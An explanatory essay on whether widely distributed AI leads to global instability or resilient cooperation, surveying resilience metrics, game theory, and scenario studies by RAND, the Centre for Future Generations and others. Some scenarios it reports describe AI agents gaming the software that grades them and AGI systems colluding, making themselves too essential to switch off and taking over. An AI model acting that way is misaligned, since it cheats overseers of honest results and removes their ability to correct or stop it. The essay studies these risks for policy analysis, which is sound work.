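# Widely distributed AI in the long run: global instability or resilient cooperation, and what would decide

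## What distributed intelligence is, and how it could turn out

Intelligence is distributed when many independent parties develop, hold or run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These parties may be states, companies, research groups or individuals, and some accounts also include the AI systems themselves. The opposite extreme is a world where one government, firm or machine controls the most capable AI and everyone else depends on it. In the long run, some researchers expect a distributed world to break down through misuse, war or uncontrolled interaction among AI systems. Others expect many capable parties to check one another, repair damage and cooperate. Part of the disagreement is over words, because "distributed" has several meanings and a world can fit one without fitting the others.

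### Basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can do, though no single definition is generally accepted. RAND (2025), an American policy research institute, defined it in a report with the Centre for Future Generations as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The political scientist Karl Mueller, speaking in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), uses the term loosely for a range of future systems that equal or beat humans at a fairly wide range of functions and can improve themselves with little human involvement. If a system can improve itself, whoever has the first one may get further and further ahead of everyone else, so a definition that includes self-improvement makes a concentrated outcome seem more likely from the start.

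*Superintelligence* is AI, or a collective of AI systems, that far outperforms humans in nearly every field.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent might read an inbox, decide which messages need an answer, send the replies and book a flight, whereas a tool might only draft an email on request. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, points out that because agents act on their own, they might replace human actors as well as assist them.

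Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with a copy of it has the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published this file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can monitor how it is used, refuse requests and cut off customers.

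### Four senses of "distributed"

"Distributed" can refer to who develops the models. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all trying to build AGI in 2025, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced plans to build it and release it openly. Development was distributed in the sense that several rivals were working on AGI. But if all of them kept their weights private, a handful of companies would still decide who may use advanced AI and for what.

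Access to AI models can be widely distributed even when their development is concentrated. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run without asking the company. But OpenAI paid for the training, and most people who downloaded the model could not have trained it themselves, nor could they train its successor. Open models also tend to trail the best closed ones, so many people may have access to some AI without having access to the strongest.

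A third meaning concerns how many agents act. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the example of self-driving cars. Each car perceives and steers for itself, yet one development system can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and pass the result to the whole fleet. Drexler thinks that this pooling of experience can give centralised development a decisive advantage. A million cars may therefore be copies of one design from one maker rather than a million independent parties, and a fault in the design would appear in all of them at once.

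Rule-making can also be distributed, even when development is concentrated. Some two hundred states can each pass their own AI laws, but the companies those laws are meant to bind are based in two or three of them. The reverse is also possible, since a single world authority could license thousands of independent developers.

Writers often conflate these meanings. A policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University favors a "distributed and multi-agent ecosystem" over a few dominant platforms, and recommends more electricity, stronger open-source development, common protocols for agents to work together, and equipment that runs AI locally. Local equipment widens access, as does open-source work, which may also spread development. The protocols make it easier for many agents to act together, but whoever writes them gains a share of the rule-making.

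### One decision-maker or many

The usual name for the concentrated end of the scale is *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A *multipolar* order has several or many centres of power, none of which can dominate the rest.

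Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that no one could oppose. A singleton may contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself, provided that it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. That last case is close to what others would call a well-organised multipolar order, and some of the argument between the two camps is about arrangements that both could accept.

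Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, above all arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. He also warns that a bad singleton would ruin everything at once. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous system loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. None of this would work inside a bad singleton. The weakness of this argument for division is that it depends on damage staying local. People can escape a bad economic policy by emigrating, but not an engineered pandemic. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would end up under a singleton, and cited the long historical growth of political units from bands to nation states and beyond.

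Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a world in which no single agent takes over. Bostrom observes that such a world is harder to analyse than one controlled by a single agent (a "singleton"), because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as what each of them wants.

The economist Robin Hanson described such a world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposed that the first machines with human-level minds would be "ems", software copies of particular human brains, and used ordinary economics to work out how a society of them would live. Both he and Bostrom expected cheap copying and open competition to push wages down towards subsistence.

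In his report, Drexler questioned the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of minds with their own goals. He described general intelligence as a growing stock of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. In this picture, improvement comes from research across a whole industry, without a self-improving agent at the centre. He did not think such a world would be inherently safe, because the same services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

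### The claim that a distributed superintelligence already exists

All three books place the distributed world in the future. RAND's 2026 paper *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier*, however, argues that a collective superintelligence is "already here but widely distributed". In its account, even an AI system of quite ordinary intelligence can spread fast, exist in endless copies and variants, work at high speed, remember an extraordinary amount and cost almost nothing per extra use. Millions of such models, agents and applications are already in circulation, most of them under nobody's control. As they multiply and coordinate, on this view, they collectively acquire abilities that no single model has. The paper concludes that governments that regulate only the leading laboratories miss much of the danger, and that open-weight models and agents need different concepts and interventions.

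Whether an AI ecosystem counts as a "superintelligence" depends on what it is compared with. Under the usual definition, a superintelligence far outperforms humans in nearly every field. The RAND claim compares the ecosystem with its own members. A group can easily do what no member can do, so by that test a city or a scientific discipline is also a superintelligence. The looser usage has some merit, since human intelligence has always been partly a property of groups, but it sets a much lower standard. The claim about control is stronger and does not depend on the term. If nobody can track or recall the models already in use, AI is to that extent distributed, and policy has to start from that fact.

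### Four endings

Predicting "instability" or "resilience" is of little use unless we can tell which has happened. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) uses "resilience" to mean a society's ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) proposes both a definition and a measure for groups that act collectively, whether they consist of people, machines or both. It defines *cooperative resilience* as a group's ability to foresee shocks that threaten its joint welfare, prepare for them, withstand them, recover and change in response.

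The measure compares two records of the same group, one with a shock and one without. For each aspect of welfare the score is

J = (T₀ + F × T₁ + G × T₂) / (T₀ + T₁ + T₂)

where T₀ is the time before the shock, T₁ the time from the shock to the lowest point, and T₂ the time from there to the end of the recovery period. F is the welfare the group actually had while things got worse, divided by what it would have had undisturbed; G is the same ratio for the recovery. Suppose a shock comes after 100 days, the low point comes 100 days later, and recovery has 200 days to run. If welfare averages 60 per cent of normal on the way down and 80 per cent on the way back, J is (100 + 60 + 160) / 400, or 0.8. A score of 1 means no loss. The formula counts the time before the shock at full value, so a late shock costs less than an early one of the same size.

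The method covers the rest of the definition in two further steps. When shocks follow one another, it averages the scores, then raises the result if the group improved or lowers it if the group declined. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. To combine several aspects of welfare, the method takes the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. Three aspects at 0.9 and one at 0.3 give 0.6, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75.

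Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested this in a simulated orchard. Agents gather apples, which regrow as long as some remain on the tree, but a tree stripped bare disappears permanently. The researchers removed apples at random or sent in two greedy bots. Agents that had learned by trial and error coped better with the lost apples, while agents running on the language model GPT-4 coped better with the bots, so resilience to one kind of shock did not predict resilience to the other. A follow-up, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), found that human groups outscored groups of GPT-4 agents. Without communication, the agents' resilience fell sharply as the shocks grew heavier. Exchanging messages helped them at every level of disruption, but they still did badly when the shocks were both frequent and severe. GPT-4 is now an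 old model and the groups were tiny, so the ranking may not last. The follow-up also exposed a problem with measuring resilience against a group's own record. A group that does badly in calm times has little to lose and can score well, so the researchers had to construct a common baseline before they could compare groups.

For the whole world, the curves would track things like deaths, food supply, economic output and how well power grids and payment systems work. *Cooperative resilience* would mean that after a shock hits several countries, the joint effort of many parties brings the curves back close to their earlier path, and that later shocks do less harm than earlier ones. *Global instability* would mean that shocks such as war, mass misuse or cascading failure spread worldwide and nobody contains them. The curves would fall in regions far from where the trouble began and would not recover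 before the next shock arrived. An observer would have to estimate the reference record from past trends, because there is no second, undisturbed Earth to measure. Years without a serious shock would be little evidence of resilience, because they don't test it.

There are two other possible outcomes besides instability and cooperation. In one, *power concentrates again*. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. One party could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop the others from catching up, or a catastrophe could persuade people that only a central authority can prevent the next one, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. Global instability may therefore be a stage on the way to a singleton. Power could also concentrate in companies rather than in a state. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on 26 crisis games played between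 April 2025 and May 2026, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies might come to rival governments. The games record what informed people fear and don't estimate how likely it is, but they do show that power can look spread across many countries while it is concentrating in a few firms.

The remaining outcome is a *stable order in which humans lose influence*. Shocks stay contained and many centres of power persist, but AI gradually takes over the work, culture and decisions through which people used to shape events, a process usually called gradual disempowerment. This outcome would be easy to mistake for success. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues define resilience by the joint welfare of a system whose members may be humans, machines or both, so a civilisation of prosperous machines and a small, marginal human population could score close to 1. Anyone who uses "resilience" to mean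 something good for people has to track human welfare and human influence separately.

### Why cooperation can fail when everyone wants it

Much of the argument over these endings uses a few ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though it may not be good for anyone. Suppose two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back in AI development or race. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first.

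| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side scores higher by racing, whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. The *assurance game*, also called the stag hunt, differs only in the reward for racing alone, which drops from 4 to 2. Each side now does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on whether the two sides trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected score only if a player thinks the other is more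 than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

The outcome therefore depends greatly on which game the parties are in. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds decisive new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play, and finds that each makes matters worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in textbook versions repetition can sustain cooperation by letting players punish a cheat later. In Root's model, cooperation could become possible if both sides face a growing risk from misuse, from AI that escapes its makers' intentions, or from the spread of dangerous systems. Shared danger lowers the 4 in the table. Belief in a winner-takes-all race raises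 it, which is one reason Mueller and David Frelinger at RAND warn against thinking of AGI in that way.

Root's model has two players, but a distributed world has many. If restraint is worthwhile only when every party shows it, each party has to trust all the others. Suppose that in the assurance game above, each party is 95 per cent sure that each of the others will comply, independently of the rest. With thirteen other parties, the chance that all of them comply is just over one half, so restraint is still the better choice. With fourteen, the chance falls below one half, and racing becomes the better choice for everyone. Actual agreements can often survive a few cheats, so they don't always need every party to comply. How many cheats they can survive depends on how much damage one can do.

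## The published scenarios: how they are built and where they end

Nobody yet knows how many parties will be able to build dangerous AI systems, how much damage one party could do by cheating, or whether the others would notice in time. Scenario writers therefore assume one set of answers, describe what would follow, and then start again with a different set. They do this to identify what would have to be true for the world to reach a given ending, rather than to forecast it, so that people can watch for those conditions.

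Writers choose their sets of answers in different ways. In a *scenario matrix*, the analyst takes two uncertainties, divides each into a few levels and writes a story for every cell of the resulting table. This method is easy to follow, but the stories also rely on assumptions about everything outside the two axes, often without stating them. *Morphological analysis* can handle more variables. The analyst lists a few possible values for each one, generates every combination, and then makes the hard choices about which to remove as contradictory or redundant. In *assumption-based planning*, which RAND researchers set out in a 1993 report, the analyst starts from a finished plan or story and identifies the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption, the analyst looks for signposts, which are events that would show it failing. For instance, if a plan depends on keeping advanced chips from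 a rival, the rival's first competitive chip factory is a signpost.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) combined a matrix with assumption-based planning in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, then asked who would gain power from it. One axis of the matrix is whether several actors race to develop AGI or one leads. The other is what happens to the power of the United States and its adversaries.

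| | US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team reviewed the literature, drafted some scenarios and held 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. Interviewees saw fewer than eight drafts, including a "New Renaissance" under strict controls, a halt to development, and a "neo-medieval" world in which non-state groups use AGI for their own ends. The team then built the eight futures above from the interviewees' reactions and further reading, so the interviews did not test the final versions. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for the size of their effects rather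 than their likelihood, and they warn that a panel made up mostly of AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical causes.

*Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* is the decentralised future that ends well, at least for the United States and its allies. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. Tools for defence improve as fast as tools for attack, so the military balance holds, and wide use of AGI helps ordinary organisations fend off cyberattacks more cheaply. The United States and its allies restrict their rivals' access to chips, data and other inputs, and the European Union and the United States adopt a single approach to regulation. China and Russia also have AGI breakthroughs but cannot make full use of them, and they fall further behind.

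This scenario requires a lot to go right. The United States must keep its lead in research and talent, and AGI must earn enough money for private firms to keep investing in it. Developers must solve alignment, the problem of making AGI reliably pursue the goals people intend. The allies must also hold together, because the United States does not control the whole chip supply chain and cannot cut off anyone's supply alone. Pavel and colleagues are unsure that a technical lead would bring lasting power, since a fast follower might get most of the benefit. In the scenario, democracies become safer by sharing AGI widely among themselves, but they also work hard to stop it from spreading further. They cooperate as a bloc, which gives their rivals good reason for resentment.

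In *Cold War 2*, AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. The United States and China end up with roughly equal systems, although each tried to cut off the other's inputs. The scenario is classed as one where adversaries gain because parity would improve China's position relative to today. Both powers deploy autonomous drones, ships, submarines and cyber weapons, confront each other over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and try to lock other countries into their own AI. Neither dares to slow down, and they cooperate little on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater openness about AGI development and "Track Two" diplomacy, in which experts outside government keep talking when officials cannot. AI is only barely distributed in this scenario, since two countries hold the capability and the rest choose which of them to use as a supplier.

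*The Wild Frontier* comes closest to global instability. Export controls on chips fail and new producers catch up. Powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. States, corporations and political radicals all run AGI for their own purposes. Leading developers try to put controls on their superintelligent systems, but others willing to take more risks train such systems too. People also give AI systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some systems malfunction badly enough to damage critical infrastructure. Governments may have to deal with sophisticated cybercrime, hostile states and sudden automation at once, and they lose power as their resources run short.

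The Wild Frontier requires many parties to want AGI, but its main assumption is that AGI is cheap and easy to develop. Pavel and colleagues compare the situation to the 1960s, when American officials feared that many countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons. Those fears did not come true, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. AGI might spread more easily, though, because producing the material for a bomb still takes large plants that are hard to hide, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them like any other file.

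*The Corked Bottle* begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors check their data centres. The United States and China both sign, then skirt the rules and continue development at a slower pace. Because monitoring is patchy, each looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or a jump in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues describe the two as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for the moment but always close to breaking down. Development mostly goes underground in the story, although the column heading describes it as halted. The treaty does keep AGI away from non-state groups, but only because AGI is still hard to build and the accident came early enough.

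Which of these four futures comes about depends mostly on how much AGI costs. If it is cheap, no government can keep it from small groups, and something like the Wild Frontier follows. If it is expensive, the outcome depends on relations among the few powers that can afford it. Close coordination between allies leads to the democratic coalition, while distrust between equally matched powers leads to Cold War 2, which an early scare could turn into the Corked Bottle. The balance between attack and defence also matters, and it separates the democratic coalition from *The New '90s*, a centralised future. In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides who gets access.

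Some of the best evidence about distribution comes from the centralised futures. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, China fears falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 when it felt threatened by American sanctions. Pavel and colleagues add that this conflict would probably not arise if AGI spread to many actors, although other dangers would. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, AGI suits surveillance and central planning so well that China pulls ahead. In *The AGI Coup*, AGI systems coordinate with one another, make themselves too essential to switch off and take over. This future is classed as centralised, although it involves several companies and many AGIs. Pavel and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could have much the same result without any collusion among machines, if people hand over authority for efficiency.

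Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. Their matrix cannot show this, because every outcome appears once on each row, so we cannot predict the outcome from whether development is centralised. The claim rests on the interviews, in which many experts said that a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than many, because untrustworthy people would get access if there were many. Some of these experts wanted a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, while others preferred American leadership with trusted partners.

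The matrix also has no separate cell for a future in which most countries share AGI and cope with it reasonably well, with no bloc dominant. Its columns show how the United States fares against its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues considered another column, in which the two sides gain together relative to the rest of the world, but folded it into the others because one side usually gains more.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

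The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began with more variables. Its researchers identified 25 developments that could change major decisions about AI, although their published tables list only 22. They then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They set aside public backlash, for example, because it matters mainly by making a treaty or a slowdown more likely. They set aside job losses because these follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the remaining nine is a yes-or-no question:

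- Can AI agents reliably plan and carry out common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse on a huge scale, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage?
- Is there a method that keeps AI aligned with its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work?
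- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations publicly available?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage over each other?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development?

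Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that let them discard every world containing them, rather than reading through all 512. They describe four rules for doing this.

Two of the rules concern worlds in which AI does not speed up its own research. The researchers thought AI would be less capable there, so they treated alignment as a minor issue. They also ruled out an arms race, because they expected that governments would not make AI a security priority without that acceleration. This second judgement is doubtful. Pavel and colleagues argue that countries may take extreme risks because of what they believe a technology will do, regardless of what it can actually do.

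Another rule excludes a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a treaty. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, since a company a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. But if the front-runner is Chinese, which may be unlikely but is logically possible, the American lead is less than a year and both conditions would hold.

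The last rule excludes scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The researchers say they dropped this case because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it was unlikely. That is reasonable for a study meant to prepare governments for trouble. But the excluded case is the hopeful one for distributed AI, in which almost anyone can run a strong model and society copes. Counting the endings is therefore a biased way to judge whether openness turns out well or badly, because one of the good results was removed at the start. None of the nine questions covers how well society can defend itself against misused open models either, since the question about safeguards is limited to closed models and biological tools.

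Applied mechanically, the four rules leave 210 worlds. The two rules about automated research allow five of the eight combinations of answers to three questions, the front-runner rule allows seven of eight, and the open-weight rule allows three of four. No rule affects the question about office tasks, which has two possible answers, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2. The researchers then used their judgement to reduce the 210 worlds to about ten. They grouped worlds with seemingly similar storylines and merged variants when changing one answer would not alter the decisions a government faced.

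Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the endings. The researchers had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers argued that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long, polarised standoff, so the researchers included both outcomes. The rise of strong open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek led to a new ending for the fastest scenario, in which many countries develop AI and research is increasingly automated. The researchers considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to, so the set does not show whether distributed AI is more likely to end one way than the other.

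### Where the decentralised stories lead

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains the finished scenarios: *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Takeoff*, each with two endings. Readers navigate them by whether automated research makes capabilities grow rapidly and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two variables in effect reduce the nine questions to a two-by-two matrix again, with the other variables inside the stories.

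*Plateau* gives the fullest account of wide access to AI. Developers run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investment dries up amid a trade war and a weak economy. By 2027 the interesting work is in small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. Local groups have adapted many of these to their own language or community. Then the leading company, called FrontierAI in the scenario, gambles on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. The scenario has two endings, one in which the run succeeds and one in which it fails.

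In "A bright winter", AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep the tools they have, and free open models hold prices down. Most people have time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and large companies and essential services adopt AI-assisted defences against rising cybercrime. No AI-designed bioweapon appears, partly because biological models remain too inaccurate and partly because new international protocols make the supply chain safer. By 2029 nearly everyone has access to AI and treats it as just another tool.

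In "Decentralised mayhem" the gamble succeeds. Within four months an open-weight company called OmniAI has a model that rivals FrontierAI's. OmniAI worries about misuse, so it holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections against retraining it for harmful purposes. Volunteers soon write their own agent software. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protections without making the model worse, and uncensored copies spread across the internet. Hackers use them to attack on a scale that overwhelms small companies, shops, logistics networks and local governments. Disinformation flourishes and trust in online news collapses.

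NATO and the EU build up their cyber defences, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Closed AI companies sell protection to small businesses that resent having to buy it. The story ends in a wary equilibrium rather than collapse, and governments and large firms regain some power. By the definitions of the four endings, this is closer to a costly recovery with some reconcentration than to lasting global instability.

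Both endings of *Plateau* involve open models and many developers, so distribution alone cannot explain why one goes well and the other badly. The second ending goes badly partly because the model is stronger and partly because governments do nothing. Policymakers overlook the breakthrough, reject calls for regulation because open models are useful in public services, and ignore OmniAI's warnings to upgrade their security. If they had spent those months on defence, the same model might have done much less harm, and the scenario would have been very close to the case the researchers left out.

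*Big AI* describes how widely distributed AI might give way to concentrated control without a war or a takeover. A series of deepfake crises in 2027 pushes the United States to restrict open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms come to dominate. In one ending, AI workers drive growth while labour and ethics lag behind. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. Misuse of widely available AI can thus lead to concentrated power, because restricting open models also removes competition for closed ones.

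### The case for many AIs, and the case against

Other writers argue for one future instead of setting out a range. In *Plural AI*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues for giving as many people as possible access to many different AI systems. Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction author born under a dictatorship in Egypt, fears concentrated power more than dispersed power. He thinks AI is much more like the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone than like nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church must control the presses. Naam thinks the Pope had good reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

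Naam argues that safety in a singleton world depends on one AI whose makers both designed it well and happened to get there first. In a plural world, safety comes from having many systems, so that no single flaw makes them all fail and people can use one company's AI to check another's. Broad access also gives defenders the tools to protect their own sites, although he expects attacks on software to get worse before defence catches up. He thinks even competition among several closed companies would be much safer than one laboratory, and that open-weight models add further protection. He doubts that the market will produce a monopoly on its own, because users can easily switch from one language model to another.

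Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want central control. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. The historical record supports him on tyranny, but less so on new technology. A technology can be good in the long run and still bring a terrible transition. Printing has been an enormous benefit, but it also helped spread the Reformation, and more than a century of religious wars followed. Naam's standard of evidence is also hard to meet for any unprecedented danger, which includes a superintelligent singleton as well as runaway AI.

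Asked what would change his mind, Naam said he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Discovering a single model that could escape and destroy humanity would meet this test. The words "by itself" exclude the Wild Frontier, where the harm comes from many people and many systems, none of which has to be that dangerous alone. Someone could therefore accept Naam's test, find that no existing model meets it, and still worry about a world full of such models.

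The opposing view is that one extinction-level model is a realistic prospect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the "light-touch" trajectory, governments leave companies largely free to develop it, much as they have so far. Barnett and Scher think this carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe through loss of control, misuse, war between great powers or permanent dictatorship. They want countries to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous development everywhere. Competition does not help much if any one competitor could make the fatal mistake. Naam and his critics disagree here mostly about the facts, since he accepts that evidence of such a model would change his conclusion. Barnett and Scher's proposal also doesn't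 fit his choice between a plural world and a singleton AI, because a halt needs strong international enforcement but doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence to enforce it.

Whether several superintelligences would be safer than one is partly a question of probability. *The polarity problem draft*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that with one superintelligence, the chance that humanity is safe is about the chance that the system is aligned. With several, humanity might survive if enough of them are aligned, and could perhaps keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The chance of safety then depends heavily on how many must be aligned. Suppose there are five superintelligences, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being aligned. If only a majority must be aligned, the chance of safety is about 84 per cent, compared with 70 per cent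 for a single system. If all five must be aligned, it drops to 17 per cent.

The assumption of independence is just as important. If every developer uses the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, all five AIs will probably fail together, and the chance of safety falls back to about 70 per cent even when a majority is enough. Having many AIs therefore protects people only if the AIs differ enough not to share the same flaws and a minority of bad ones cannot do irreparable harm. According to the essay, a multipolar world also endangers humans in other ways, even when many of the superintelligences are aligned.

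Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, makes a more modest claim in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She argues that people have examined the risks of a multipolar world closely but those of a unipolar world too little, so the multipolar world may be the lesser evil. She also describes scenarios between the two extremes, in which a few governments might run national projects or a broad range of companies and nonprofits might work on shared ones.

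Duettmann's evidence consists mostly of technologies that could make a multipolar outcome work. One is seL4, the core of a highly secure operating system. Each part can access only what it has explicit permission to access, so an intruder who breaks into one part gains little, and engineers have proved this isolation mathematically. Another is personal AI assistants that find trading partners, negotiate terms and check that everyone follows through, which would make agreements easier to make without a central broker. She accepts that many parties may get caught in races that none of them wants and that small groups may gain the means to kill very large numbers of people. She thinks longer timelines would favour a distributed world because smaller developers would have time to catch up.

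The seL4 example shows that a secure system can be made of breakable parts when one team designs how they fit together and decides what each may access. It is weaker evidence about rival states and companies, which have no such designer. They would have to agree on the architecture first, and that agreement is the difficult part. The Foresight Institute's pathway to 2035 addresses the practical side of this problem. It builds on "d/acc", a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not need a central authority. The pathway describes a desired outcome, so it is better evidence about what would have to be built than about how likely that outcome is.

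### The factors proposed as decisive

The writers disagree about where distributed AI leads partly because they treat different factors as decisive. Some of these factors are compatible. For example, cheap AGI could make distribution unavoidable, while the strength of society's defences determines how much harm follows.

| Source | Proposed decisive factor | Better ending if | Worse ending if |
|---|---|---|---|
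| Pavel and colleagues | How centralised AGI development is, which depends heavily on its cost | Allies coordinate and defence keeps pace | AGI is cheap and nobody can control its spread |
| Centre for Future Generations | How fast capabilities grow and how many actors develop them | Progress is slow enough for society to adapt | Strong open models arrive before defences do |
| Naam | How concentrated power is | Many people have access to many competing systems | One company or state controls AI, or a single model can cause extinction |
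| Barnett and Scher | Whether governments can halt dangerous development | Countries build the means to stop together | Companies carry on with little restraint |
| *The polarity problem draft* | How many superintelligences are aligned, and how many need to be | A critical mass is aligned | Too few are, or conflict among them harms people anyway |
| Duettmann | Whether technologies for security and cooperation are ready | Many parties can make and enforce agreements cheaply | Races continue and small groups can do enormous damage |
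| Foresight Institute's d/acc pathway | Whether defensive, decentralised technologies get ahead | Protection spreads as widely as AI does | Attack improves faster |

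## Whether capability stays distributed

Global instability and resilient cooperation are both possible only if many companies or states continue to have powerful AI. If one got far enough ahead, the others would stop mattering, and the outcome would depend on how the leader behaved.

Several forces push AI capability towards a few developers. Training a leading model takes more specialised chips than most organisations can afford. Export controls, such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, prevent some organisations that could afford the chips from buying them. Once AI systems do much of AI research, the developer with the best system may also improve fastest. But capability also spreads as developers publish their models' weights, rivals learn from each other's products or steal each other's files, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls.

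### How a constant lag becomes a large lead

Suppose capability doubles every D months and a rival follows the leader's path L months behind. After t months the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D) and the rival by 2^((t − L)/D), so the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the rival. The table shows this ratio.

| Capability doubles every | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
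| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

A rival that stays exactly four months behind the leader can still fall from half of the leader's capability to a sixteenth, because both are advancing faster. Ord (2026) gives this as one reason to worry about AI that speeds up AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, since a wider gap makes a winner-takes-all contest more likely.

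The Decoder reports, for example, on a Lyptus Research study that measured AI systems by the length of the hacking tasks they can do, in human working time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, so they can do tasks about half as long. If the length had doubled every 9.8 months, the average pace since 2019, the same lag would mean closed models could do tasks only about 1.5 times as long as open models could.

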